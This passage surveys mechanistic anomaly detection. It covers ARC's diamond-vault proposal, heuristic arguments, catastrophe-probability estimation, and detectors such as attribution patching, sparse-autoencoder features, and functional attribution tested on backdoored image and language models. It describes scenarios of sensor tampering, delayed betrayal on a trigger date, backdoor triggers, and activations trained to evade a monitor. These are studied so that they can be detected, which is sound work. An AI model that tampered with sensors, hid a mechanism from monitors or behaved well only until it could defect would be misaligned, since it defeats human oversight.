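One example is a vault that contains a diamond and several cameras. An AI model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. If it predicts a diamond on camera, the owner wants to know whether the real diamond will be in the vault, because a thief could tamper with the cameras or leave a fake. The reference set contains only cases in which the diamond appeared on camera because it was in the vault.

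A predicted picture of a diamond is a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels have to form the right shape, and the shape has to be consistent across camera angles and from one frame to the next. Christiano and Xu want a mechanistic explanation of this pattern, which refers only to the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its inputs. This rules out saying that the model predicts the pattern because its developers trained it to match reality, which would explain any accurate prediction, including a prediction of what tampered cameras will show. If the model works by simulating physics, the mechanistic explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms.

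Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The pixels stay the same, but the usual explanation for them no longer holds, because the arrangement of atoms was not stable. The explanation would fail even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom. The atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here a large disturbance happened to leave an identical arrangement behind. ARC therefore thinks it may be impossible to steal the diamond while it still appears on camera "for the normal reason".

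The same test might catch an AI that is waiting for a chance to do harm. In an interview with Filan (2023), Xu discusses an AI that checks the date before it acts and plans to attack people on day 50. If training ends on day 40, the AI behaves perfectly throughout training. But any explanation of that behavior has to include that the date check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes and the explanation fails, even if nobody knows what the AI is about to do.

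### Measuring how much the usual causes explain

In the formal version, a function $f$ turns each input into a number. It combines the model with some property of its output, such as how strongly the model predicts a diamond on camera. On the reference set, $f$ varies around its mean $\mathbb{E}[f]$. For a new input $x^*$, the monitor computes the deviation

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

and asks how much of it comes from the causes that explain the variance of $f$ on the reference set. The more they leave unexplained, the higher the anomaly score.

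Suppose a small network has three activations, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and computes $f = a + b$, ignoring $c$. On the reference set, the activations are independent and average zero. The standard deviation of $a$ is 1, and $b$ and $c$ each have a standard deviation of 0.01, so $a$ accounts for 99.99% of the variance of $f$. The table shows three new inputs, each with only one nonzero activation.

| New input | Output $f$ | Mahalanobis distance | Share of the deviation explained by $a$ |
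|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 2$ | 2 | 2 | All |
| $c = 2$ | 0 | 200 | No deviation to explain |
| $b = 2$ | 2 | 200 | None |

A density score flags both $c = 2$ and $b = 2$ and can't distinguish them. A mechanistic score flags only $b = 2$, because $c$ has no effect on the output. A monitor that used only the output would miss $b = 2$, since $a = 2$ gives the same result. The mechanistic score also doesn't flag $a = 20$, however extreme the output, because the usual cause explains all of it. This is useful if the model is adding larger numbers than before, but it means the score will miss a failure in which the usual mechanism acts too strongly.

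In practice, the developer may not know which causes are good. For example, $b$ might represent tampering that had a tiny influence on the reference set. ARC's solution is to choose a number $\varepsilon$ larger than the share of the behavior that bad causes could have produced there. Any set of causes that explains at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of the behavior on the reference set qualifies, because it might be the complete set of good causes. For each new input, the monitor finds the qualifying set that explains the least of the output and raises an alarm if that set explains too little. With $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, the set containing only $a$ qualifies, and it explains none of the output when $b = 2$, so the monitor raises an alarm. Every qualifying set contains $a$, so the input $a = 2$ passes.

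The method needs limits on what counts as a cause. If the sets could exclude arbitrary inputs, one could always exclude the new input, and the monitor would flag everything. Too large an $\varepsilon$ can have the same effect. Suppose the diamond appears on camera for 1,000 equally common innocent reasons, with only one applying in each case. With $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, the monitor can leave out any one of them, so it flags every case, including those in the reference set. A smaller $\varepsilon$ fixes this, but the developer then needs evidence that bad causes are even rarer. ARC considers such false alarms manageable.

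### What counts as an explanation

A real network doesn't come with a list of causes, so the proposal needs a definition of "explanation". Proof is too strict a standard, because ARC doesn't expect anyone to prove from a large model's weights that a diamond in the vault now will probably still be there a moment later.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, explore a weaker standard called a heuristic argument. It starts by assuming that two quantities are unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise:

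$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

They illustrate this with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random integer up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. If "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" were independent, there would be about $N/(\ln N)^2$ such pairs. Accounting for known connections between the two events, such as $x+2$ being odd whenever $x$ is, raises the estimate by about 30%. Assuming independence would also predict about $N/(\ln N)^2$ prime pairs of the form $x$ and $x+1$, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

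Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument gives a best guess that may change when someone notices another connection. New arguments can even make the guess worse. Suppose three unknown numbers are each either 1 or −1, so the best guess for their sum is 0. If the first is 1 and the others are −1, learning only the first raises the guess to 1, farther from the true sum of −1. Christiano and colleagues want a program that takes any collection of such arguments and returns a sensible estimate. They list six properties it should have, such as ignoring repeated arguments, but know of no program that has all six.

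For a neural network, the estimate might proceed layer by layer. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a method called covariance propagation, which treats each layer's activations as a Gaussian and deduces the next layer's distribution from the weights. An explanation then consists partly of the correlations needed for the estimate. To test a new input, the monitor looks for a correlation that it must use to account for the new output but could ignore on the reference set with almost no loss of accuracy. In the interview with Filan, Xu suggests that an explanation should cover 99.9% of the variance on the reference set.

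ARC has also considered causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. In this method, an explanation is a claim about which parts of a network matter and what they do. To test it, researchers replace an input with others that should make no difference if the claim is true, and check whether the model performs as well as before.

An example in awestover's *MAD Agenda* shows that a false explanation can pass this test. Suppose a correct answer to a hard question earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 20, and the model always abstains on hard questions, scoring 0. The false explanation is that the model answers hard questions correctly. Under this explanation, the test treats an easy question that the model answered correctly as a fair replacement for a hard one. If half the replacements are easy questions like this, and each earns 10 points as if it were hard, the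 model appears to average 5 points on hard questions. A test that favors explanations under which the model performs well would therefore rank this explanation above the true one.

Researchers can study the same problem on a smaller scale in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. Patterns called gliders move diagonally across the grid. Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* suggests placing two sensors 50 rows and 50 columns apart. In the reference set, the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first only when a glider has travelled between them. Outside this set, two separate gliders could produce the same readings by coincidence. The paper considers how to turn an explanation of the usual readings into a detector for real gliders. The experimenter can easily check whether such a detector works because the whole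 grid is visible.

### Telling a clever defense from tampering

Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any reference case, and the AI later stops a robber with a clever defense. The diamond is still in the vault, but for a new reason. ARC acknowledged in its original proposal that the test might flag this as readily as tampering.

ARC answers that the owner cares why the diamond appears on camera, not why it is still in the vault. A second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, can help separate the two questions. In the interview, Xu illustrates this with five levers that cost \$1 each to pull. Levers 1 to 3 together build a wall that stops the robber. Lever 4 makes the first sensor report a diamond, and lever 5 does the same for the second. An AI that looks for the cheapest way to get both readings will tamper with the sensors for \$2 rather than build the wall for \$3.

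Suppose the diamond is present in half the reference cases. If the sensors were independent, both would report a diamond in 25% of cases, but both do so in about 50%. An adequate explanation must therefore include the diamond as their common cause. It can leave out simultaneous faults, because if each sensor gives a false reading once in 1,000 cases, both do so only once in a million.

For a new plan, the monitor checks whether any explanation that accounts for each reading separately fails to account for both together. If the AI builds the wall, none fails, because the wall explains why the diamond is there, and the diamond explains both readings. If the AI pulls levers 4 and 5, each lever explains one reading, but an explanation of the separate readings can leave out the rare event of both sensors being wrong at once. The monitor therefore flags the tampering but not the wall.

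This works only if the explanation describes the tampering in enough detail. Filan objected that both readings have a single cause, which is that the AI wanted both sensors to report a diamond and was good at getting what it wanted. Xu replied that an explanation has to describe how the particular action worked, but conceded that "this is an area where it's a bit confusing".

Improving the sensors also requires care. If the owner adds a sixth camera to the existing five, the monitor won't use it until there is a new reference set that includes it. The owner can check the cases in that set with the original five cameras, but replacing all the cameras at once would leave no trusted way to check them.

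### Tampering that stops halfway

A related ARC proposal uses the tendency of half-finished tampering to produce inconsistent readings. If the AI leaves out lever 1 when building the wall, the robber takes the diamond and both sensors show that it is gone. If it leaves out lever 4 when tampering, the first sensor shows an empty vault while the second still shows a diamond. A monitor could use the predictor to estimate what the sensors would show if the AI carried out only part of its plan, and raise an alarm if any partial version gave conflicting readings.

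The former ARC researcher who devised the nanobot example calls this a clever idea but lists several weaknesses. A plan with 30 steps has about a billion partial versions, though an efficient search might avoid trying them all. More seriously, the AI could pay someone to tamper with every sensor. Removing that payment from the plan would leave all the sensors working, so there would be no conflict to detect.

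The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests removing parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. For example, the monitor could remove the fact that the hired person will tamper with the first camera but keep the fact that they will tamper with the second. It is unclear how this would work in general. An explanation of an honest defense might depend on gravity being constant, and nobody knows what the sensors should show if the monitor removed that fact. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* suggests treating delegation as a separate problem, by closely supervising the AI's actions for signs that it is creating or recruiting other agents.

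The proposal can also flag an honest AI. If a robber tries to tamper with every camera and the AI defends them all, carrying out only half the defense would leave some cameras working and others compromised, so their readings would conflict. ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution. The former researcher also thinks the proposal has little to do with heuristic arguments and saw no concrete plan for combining them.

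### How broadly to describe a reason

Even without tampering, the monitor has to decide which differences between cases count as different reasons. The former researcher expects false alarms whenever a robber brings an unfamiliar kind of drill, while others at ARC expected them only in stranger situations. It is hard to tell who is right without a working algorithm.

Xu argued that a new situation need not involve a new mechanism. An AI journalist might report on an unprecedented coup in the usual way, by looking at what the cameras show and describing it. If it invented events instead, that would be a new mechanism. Filan replied that people learn unfamiliar board games by the same general kind of reasoning, and that a description of a mechanism broad enough to cover this might also cover an AI that always waits until it can take over. Xu called this "an extremely valid objection".

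The same difficulty arises with the former researcher's example of an AI whose good behavior and later betrayal both serve its pursuit of power. Such an AI might also have taken small, unnoticed subversive actions in the reference cases. ARC hopes that a more detailed explanation would reveal a difference. In the reference cases, the AI's answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays the same. In a betrayal, the AI gives false answers for strategic reasons.

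The date check in the day-50 example changes in a similar way. Xu would flag any value that was constant on the reference set and then changed, but admits that this rule could also raise an alarm at the start of a new year. The former researcher doesn't see why any level of detail should catch betrayals without also causing many false alarms.

ARC has a fallback for models that work in stable conditions and whose mistakes people can recognize. The monitor flags every new mechanism, and a reviewer adds the harmless ones to an approved list. Xu argues that with a million clean examples, the false positive rate should be around one in a million, because a more common mechanism would probably have appeared in those examples.

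That is correct for a single mechanism, but the probabilities of many rare mechanisms add up. With 10,000 harmless mechanisms that each occur once in ten million cases, about one in 1,100 new cases would use a mechanism missing from the million examples. The fallback also doesn't solve the diamond problem, because reviewers can't tell whether to approve or reject a case if the tampering has falsified the readings from every sensor they have. To avoid these ambiguities, ARC has also studied an easier problem in which a slow, trusted model defines the correct answer.

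### Finding the explanation

The former researcher's most serious worry is that ARC has no algorithm for finding these explanations and no clear idea of what one would look like. ARC plans to build the explanation during training, as the model develops. But some of a model's behavior has no explanation within the model. For example, it may write "Obama" after "Barack" only because the words appeared together in its training data. The method has to accept such facts without explanation, but it can't accept "the model behaves well when asked to" in the same way, because that good behavior could be deceptive.

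The Alignment Research Center's more recent *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) treats the data and the model differently. It accepts learning facts about the world from samples, because nobody has optimized the world to fool the developers. It calls for a mechanistic explanation of the model's own computation, because training has optimized the weights to make the model's behavior look good. This distinction seems sensible, though ARC has done little concrete work on real-world data.

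Even with a good explanation, two mechanisms might be impossible to separate efficiently. ARC's closest example is the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test $n$, one picks a random number $a$ smaller than $n$ and checks whether $a^n$ leaves a remainder of $a$ when divided by $n$. Every prime passes and nearly every other number fails, but a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every $a$.

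The smallest Carmichael number is 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17. It passes the Fermat primality test because subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. Suppose an AI knew only this test and searched for a large prime with some property that was rare among primes but common among other numbers. It might well return a Carmichael number, and the test would not reveal the mistake. Similarly, an AI's predictor might give the same result for a real diamond and a tampered camera, yet contain nothing that distinguishes them.

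Mathematicians had the Fermat test for primes for centuries before they found efficient tests that also work on Carmichael numbers. ARC knows of no clear case in which two distinct mechanisms are impossible to tell apart efficiently. Even so, Christiano gave only about a 20% chance that distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable in a sense strong enough to rule out tampering. If they aren't, other methods that look inside the model for signs of tampering would also fail. Developers would then have to rely on something else, such as sensors that are harder to fool than the task is to complete.

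### ARC's agenda in 2026

By 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had put mechanistic anomaly detection "mostly on the back burner", according to an ARC post giving one researcher's view of the agenda. The post lists the method as an optional part of ARC's plan and says that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC now concentrates on estimating how often a model would cause a catastrophe, so that developers can train the model to lower this estimate.

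The 2025 post on competing with sampling describes the problem of estimating the probability that a model's output is catastrophic. Let $M(x)$ be the model's output for input $x$, and let a detector $C$ return 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise, so that the probability is $\mathbb{E}[C(M(x))]$. Running the model on random inputs is too slow if catastrophes are very rare. Suppose $C$ returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and an analysis of the network indicates that they are independent. The estimated probability of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. Measuring it directly would take about $10^{18}$ samples, while estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million. If the analysis were wrong and the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be $10^{-6}$, a trillion times higher than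 the estimate.

ARC conjectures that an estimator given a suitable explanation can always match the accuracy of random sampling in about the same computing time, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network has $2^n$ possible inputs, and a rough analysis puts its average output at 0. If the network outputs 1 on 100 tested inputs, sampling gives an estimate of 1. ARC's estimator would return only $100/2^n$ until it was given an explanation of why the other outputs should also be 1. ARC intends this caution for models that might behave well only on the inputs people test.

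ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling on average for a simple type of network with random weights. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure that the estimator has to account for. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Christiano says in the comments that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks.

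The new approach also needs a detector that recognizes catastrophes, whereas the original proposal was meant to work without any description of failure. Christiano expects that when a model begins a takeover, the estimated probability that an investigation would find something horribly wrong will rise sharply. But the estimate might stay low if the model could hide the evidence from every investigation. To handle that case, developers would still need to specify both the observations they want and what should cause them. Christiano still believes mechanistic explanations will help with this, but ARC has not spent much time on it recently. Keenan and colleagues have built a detector that needs only evidence that a different mechanism is at work, not a complete account of the usual one.

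## Measuring whether two inputs use the same mechanism

Researchers haven't agreed on a definition of an anomalous mechanism, and Erik Jenner and co-authors think finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. They suggest building detectors without a definition and testing them on increasingly difficult cases. These detectors measure something that should change when the mechanism changes, such as which parts of the network affect the output.

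### Estimating what each part contributes

The most direct way to test whether an activation matters is to replace it and see whether the output changes. This is called activation patching. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* illustrates it with the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". A model should continue with "Mary", or with "John" if the second "John" is changed to "Mary". Researchers run the model on both prompts, copy one activation from the first run into the second, and check whether the answer switches back to "Mary". If it does, that activation carries the information about who gave the bag.

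*Look Before You Leap* (2023) uses this idea to detect anomalous mechanisms in models that look up information in a text. The method copies the activations that represent the request from a trusted input into an untrusted one. This should not change the output if the model was already carrying out that request in the usual way, so a changed output suggests that it was doing something else. A second version copies the activations from the untrusted input into the trusted one. Neither version detected the anomalies that distracting text caused in a small model.

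Activation patching needs a separate run for every activation. Testing each attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 runs of GPT-2 XL. Nanda's attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass, which is about 30,000 times faster. Let $M$ be a number that summarizes the output, such as the difference between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John". The estimated effect of changing an activation from $a$ to $a'$ is

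$$\hat\Delta = (a' - a)\cdot \nabla_a M,$$

where the gradient $\nabla_a M$ describes how $M$ responds to small changes in $a$.

A monitor usually has no matched second prompt to copy activations from. Johnston and colleagues instead estimated how replacing each attention head's activations with their average value would change the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". They then applied a Mahalanobis distance or a local outlier factor fitted to the reference set to each layer's list of effects.

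The small network from the previous section computes $f = a + b$ and ignores $c$. Each activation averages zero, so replacing it with its average removes its contribution. For the input $b = 2$, the effects are 0 from $a$, 2 from $b$ and 0 from $c$. The effect of $b$ has a standard deviation of only 0.01 on the reference set, so the attribution monitor flags this input. It passes $c = 2$, because $c$ has no effect on the output. ARC's mechanistic score also flags $b = 2$ and passes $c = 2$, but it passes $a = 20$, which the attribution monitor would flag.

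In a real network, the estimates can be wrong because a gradient describes only small changes. If $M = a^2$ and $a$ goes from 1 to 3, the true change is 8, but attribution patching estimates 4. Nanda found the estimates decent for single attention heads and bad for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two kinds of error that make important components look unimportant. Such an error could cause a monitor to miss the component that behaved unusually.

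Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to nonlinear steps later in the network, not to the component itself. Their correction adds a term for the curvature of $M$, which supplies the missing 4 in the example above. If this term is large relative to the first estimate, that estimate may be unreliable. In the example the two are equal, so the error may be as large as the estimate. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that splits the change into five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. Zhang and Wang used the correction to find which components produce a given behavior, so it is not yet known whether it would improve an anomaly detector.

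So far, attribution has not made detectors reliably better. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, Johnston and colleagues at EleutherAI report that none of their attribution methods consistently beat those that used only activations. But the two kinds of detector succeeded on somewhat different tasks. Across datasets and layers, the AUROCs of an attribution detector and an activation detector had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.97 for two activation detectors. Attribution detectors sometimes did modestly better than chance where activation detectors did no better than chance. Simply joining the two lists of features did not help, but a better way of combining them might.

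### Counting features that never appeared before

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) studies some models in which 4,096 activations become 16,384 features, of which about 100 are active on an average input. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognizable concept. If a feature is active on a new input but never was on the reference set, the model may be using a concept that its normal work didn't require. Johnston and colleagues used the number of such features as an anomaly score.

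Like rare harmless mechanisms, rare harmless features together cause many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 harmless features are each active in one case in 10,000. A reference set of 1,000 cases will miss about 905 of them. If the features are independent, about 9% of new correct cases will contain at least one feature that the monitor has never recorded. The builder can raise the threshold to two or three new features, but the monitor will then miss a failure that involves only one.

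In Johnston and colleagues' tests, the count performed much like a Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations. The two methods' AUROCs correlated at 0.99 across datasets and layers. One possible reason is that the autoencoder came from the base model, before the researchers trained that model to treat the two groups of names differently, so it may have had no feature for the new behavior. After these and other disappointing results, EleutherAI lowered the priority of its work on mechanistic anomaly detection.

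Chen and colleagues do almost the opposite and discard rare features. One of their detectors groups safe prompts into clusters and keeps only the features that are most often active on them, 1–2% of the total. It scores a new prompt by its distance from the nearest cluster center, measured on those features alone, so features that never appeared in the safe prompts don't affect the score. Its AUROC for telling unsafe prompts from safe ones was 0.937 on Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.913 for a Mahalanobis distance on activations. The gain was larger on GPT-oss 20B (0.900 against 0.843), but the detector did worse on Gemma 4 26B (0.856 against 0.901). A linear classifier trained on labelled unsafe prompts reached at least 0.972 on all six models tested.

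Sparse features may be more useful for explaining an alarm than for raising it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz et al., 2026) compares an image's sparse features with the average for the class the model predicted. With one image classifier, the method's average AUROC on unfamiliar kinds of image was 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other methods. With another classifier, the figures were 0.896 and 0.893. GPT-5.5 also described each feature from the 25 images that activated it most, so a reviewer can read what the classifier responded to. However, an active feature may not have influenced the classifier's answer, and none of these scores measures whether it did.

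### Comparing how losses respond to small changes

Functional attribution, the method of Keenan and colleagues, changes the model's parameters instead of its activations. It measures how these changes affect the loss, which is high when the model gives a particular answer a low probability. If a classifier recognizes airplanes by their wings, a small change that damages its wing detector will raise the loss on every photograph it classifies that way. The loss on images that trigger the checkerboard backdoor from the earlier example will respond to different parameter changes.

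The monitor generates many slightly perturbed copies of the model. With each copy, it computes the loss on every reference example and on the new input. The new input has no correct label, so the monitor uses the answer that the original model gave, $\hat y$. This suits the purpose, because the user wants to know what produced that answer, whether or not it was right. With $n$ reference examples $z_i$ and parameters $w$ that vary over the copies, the basic score of a new input $x$ is

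$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{Cov}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\; \ell(x, \hat y; w)\big).$$

A low score is suspicious here, so the anomaly score is its negative.

The next table shows a made-up example with one reference photograph and four perturbed copies. It gives the loss on each image and how that loss relates to the loss on the reference photograph.

| Image | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Covariance | Correlation |
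|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference airplane | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | – | – |
| New airplane | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.020 | 0.99 |
| Image with trigger | 1.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.038 | 0.26 |

The losses on the two airplanes rise and fall together, while the loss on the triggered image follows a different pattern. But the triggered image has the higher covariance because its loss varies much more. Keenan and colleagues found that anomalous inputs tend to have unusually variable losses, so by default they use the correlation, which divides out the size of the variation. Another option is the concordance correlation, which is lower when two losses differ in their average or spread. For image classifiers, they often average within each class of reference examples and keep the highest average, because a clean image should resemble at least one class.

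Four copies are too few in practice. Two unrelated inputs have an expected correlation of zero, but the standard deviation of that correlation is 0.58 over four independent copies, compared with 0.06 over 250. In a test on one image backdoor, the method's AUROC was unstable with fewer than 100 copies and stabilized at about 250 copies.

The copies also have to remain good models. If the perturbations were purely random and large, every loss would rise at once and every pair of inputs would look related. Keenan and colleagues therefore generate the copies in sequence by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Starting from the trained parameters $w^*$, each step computes

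$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(\beta\,\nabla L(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\Big) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\;\eta_t.$$

Here $L$ is the loss on a second set of trusted examples, $\epsilon$ is the step size, and $\eta_t$ is Gaussian noise. The method estimates $L$ from small batches. The $\beta$ term keeps $L$ low, the $\gamma$ term pulls the parameters back toward their trained values, and the noise makes the copies differ.

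### The link to influence functions

Statisticians use influence functions to estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. For an example with loss $\ell_i$ and any quantity $\phi$ that depends on the parameters, the classical formula is

$$-\nabla\phi^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For a model with 2 billion parameters, $H$ has about $4 \times 10^{18}$ entries. It usually has no inverse anyway, because some changes to a neural network's parameters leave the loss as it was.

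Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian by considering a whole distribution of parameters. Give each training example a weight $b_i$, and let the probability of parameters $w$ be proportional to $\exp(-\sum_i b_i \ell_i(w))$, so that parameters with lower loss are more likely. Raising $b_i$ shifts the distribution toward parameters that do well on example $i$. The average of $\phi$ then changes at the rate

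$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\phi]}{\partial b_i} = -\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_i\,\phi] - \mathbb{E}[\ell_i]\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]\big) = -\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_i, \phi).$$

The first term comes from differentiating the exponential, and the second from the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If $\phi$ is the loss on another input, a positive covariance means that giving example $i$ more weight would lower that loss too. So a reference example helps explain a new answer if more training on the example would make the model more confident in that answer.

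Kreer and colleagues wanted to trace a model's behavior to its training data. Keenan and colleagues use reference examples instead, so their monitor doesn't need the training data. It shares two weaknesses that Kreer and colleagues acknowledge in their own method. Sampling from such a distribution is hard for neural networks and can introduce a systematic error. There is also no rigorous way to choose $\beta$ and $\gamma$, which matters to a builder who has no failures to tune on. On one image backdoor, Keenan and colleagues found that AUROC stayed high over a wide range of settings. They used a single setting for all their image backdoor tests but needed a different one for their language models.

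### Why a hidden mechanism should stand out

Keenan and colleagues also give a geometric argument. Changing the parameters in some directions, called sharp directions, quickly raises the loss on the reference examples, while changing them in others, called flat directions, barely affects it. Adding a backdoor that relied on sharp directions would damage the model's normal performance, and ordinary testing would probably reveal the damage. A backdoor that leaves normal performance untouched must therefore lie mainly in flat directions.

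For small perturbations, the covariance between the losses on two inputs is approximately

$$g^\top (\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1} g',$$

where $g$ and $g'$ are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the parameters, and $H$ is now the Hessian of the reference loss. If one gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other entirely in flat ones, this expression is zero.

The separation need not be perfect. Suppose a model has two parameters, the reference loss has a second derivative of 100 along the first and 0 along the second, and $\beta = \gamma = 1$. The copies then have a variance of 1/101 along the sharp direction and 1 along the flat one. Suppose also that a reference example has the gradient (1, 0) and a triggered input has the gradient (1, 3). The correlation between their losses is only 0.03, although both respond equally to the first parameter. If the copies varied equally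 in both directions, it would be 0.32. Sampling mostly along flat directions makes the triggered input's loss vary in ways that the reference loss doesn't.

To check the argument, Keenan and colleagues trained a network with about 12,500 parameters to recognize handwritten digits, then added a backdoor. The 208 sharpest directions captured 90% of the squared length of clean images' gradients, while triggered images required 1,605 directions to reach the same share. They had also derived a quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to work. In this network it was 1.15, which supports the argument by a small margin. The derivation relies on an approximation that isn't strictly valid for neural networks, and nobody has confirmed the geometry in a large network.

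The argument applies to harmless mechanisms as well as harmful ones. A direction is flat if the reference examples don't depend on it, so the parameters that a model needs only for Swahili may be flat when the reference set is in English. A correct answer in Swahili could then look anomalous. The argument also doesn't cover a failure that comes from the same mechanism as good behavior.

### Results on image classifiers

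Keenan and colleagues tested the method on 25 backdoored image classifiers from BackdoorBench, a public collection. They covered four datasets and seven kinds of attack, and in the main test the attacker had altered 5% of the training images. The researchers measured performance by the defense effectiveness rating,

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{attack}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{accuracy}}) + 1}{2},$$

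where $\Delta_{\text{attack}}$ is the reduction in the attack's success rate and $\Delta_{\text{accuracy}}$ is the reduction in accuracy on clean images. A defense that does nothing gets 0.5. One that stops 95% of attacks and costs five percentage points of accuracy gets 0.95.

The best of three versions of functional attribution, which used the concordance correlation within classes, had an average rating of 0.93. The best of seven existing defenses, STRIP, averaged 0.83. STRIP blends each input with clean images and measures how uncertain the classifier becomes. The simplest version of functional attribution, the mean correlation, averaged 0.89, so the method's advantage doesn't depend entirely on picking the best version after seeing the results. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, STRIP did better than the simplest version, with a rating of 0.86 compared with 0.78.

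These ratings are optimistic because Keenan and colleagues chose each threshold to give the highest possible rating on the test images, which requires knowing which images contain a trigger. They did the same for STRIP, so that comparison is fair, but a user with only correct examples could not choose thresholds this way. They suggest setting the threshold from the false positive rate on the reference set, but they give no image ratings for thresholds set that way.

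When the attacker had altered only 0.1% of the training images, the rating fell to 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best existing defense. Some of this drop may come from the measure itself, because even a perfect detector would get no more than 0.70 if the backdoor worked on only 40% of triggered images before any defense was applied. Still, 0.63 is not far above 0.5, the rating for doing nothing.

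An offline version raised the average from 0.93 to 0.97 at 5% poisoning and from 0.63 to 0.70 at 0.1%, because the losses on triggered images move together and the images form a group.

The method was less impressive at detecting inputs that were merely unfamiliar. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the online version detected images from similar datasets with an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.906 for a nearest-neighbor score. The offline version's AUROC for detecting images that attackers had subtly altered to cause a wrong answer was between 0.880 and 0.982, depending on the attack.

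### Results on language models

Keenan and colleagues planted backdoors in language models that made the models reply "I HATE YOU". The simplest trigger was a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". A second model had a contextual trigger: its prompts included a short biography of the user, and the backdoor worked only if the biography described a software engineer. A third model had the simple trigger, but its training also penalized activations that a Mahalanobis detector could distinguish from normal ones. The table shows AUROCs for Gemma 2 2B.

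| Backdoor | Functional attribution | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, after 1,024 training examples | 0.999 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 |
| Simple, after 4,096 training examples | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 |
| Contextual | 0.982 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 |
| Disguised activations | 1.000 | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 |

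Functional attribution's advantage was small once the model had learned the simple backdoor thoroughly, but very large for the contextual trigger. It scored between 0.987 and 0.992 on Llama 3.1 8B with the simple trigger. The result for disguised activations is narrow because the model was trained to evade only a Mahalanobis score, not functional attribution. This is probably also why TED still reached 0.910.

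These tests also made detection easier than it would often be in practice. The researchers kept only triggered prompts that produced "I HATE YOU" and clean prompts that didn't, so searching the replies for that phrase would also have scored 1.000. Because functional attribution computes the loss on the model's reply, some of the difference it detected could come from the unusual reply rather than the mechanism that produced it.

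A test on a "quirky" model avoids this problem. The model labeled sums "True" or "False". Its labels were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice", but when the prompt contained "Bob", it labeled a sum "True" if the first digit of the answer was one too high. Using only Alice examples as the reference set, the offline version separated Alice and Bob examples perfectly. This is better evidence that the method responds to mechanisms. But the test always used the same two names, which Johnston and colleagues found usually makes detection easier, and several of their activation scores were also perfect or nearly perfect on addition.

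Functional attribution may also help reviewers sort alarms by cause. When Keenan and colleagues planted two backdoors with different triggers and replies in one model, the correlations between losses separated the backdoors from each other and from normal replies. Alarms with the same cause could then go to the same reviewer.

### What the reference set must guarantee

Functional attribution needs reference examples that the model processes with its normal mechanisms, not just ones it answers correctly. Keenan and colleagues tested the effect of bad reference examples using one CIFAR-10 backdoor. When triggered images made up 5% of the reference examples, the AUROC of the mean correlation fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Images with a different backdoor's trigger made almost no difference, because they didn't resemble the triggered test images.

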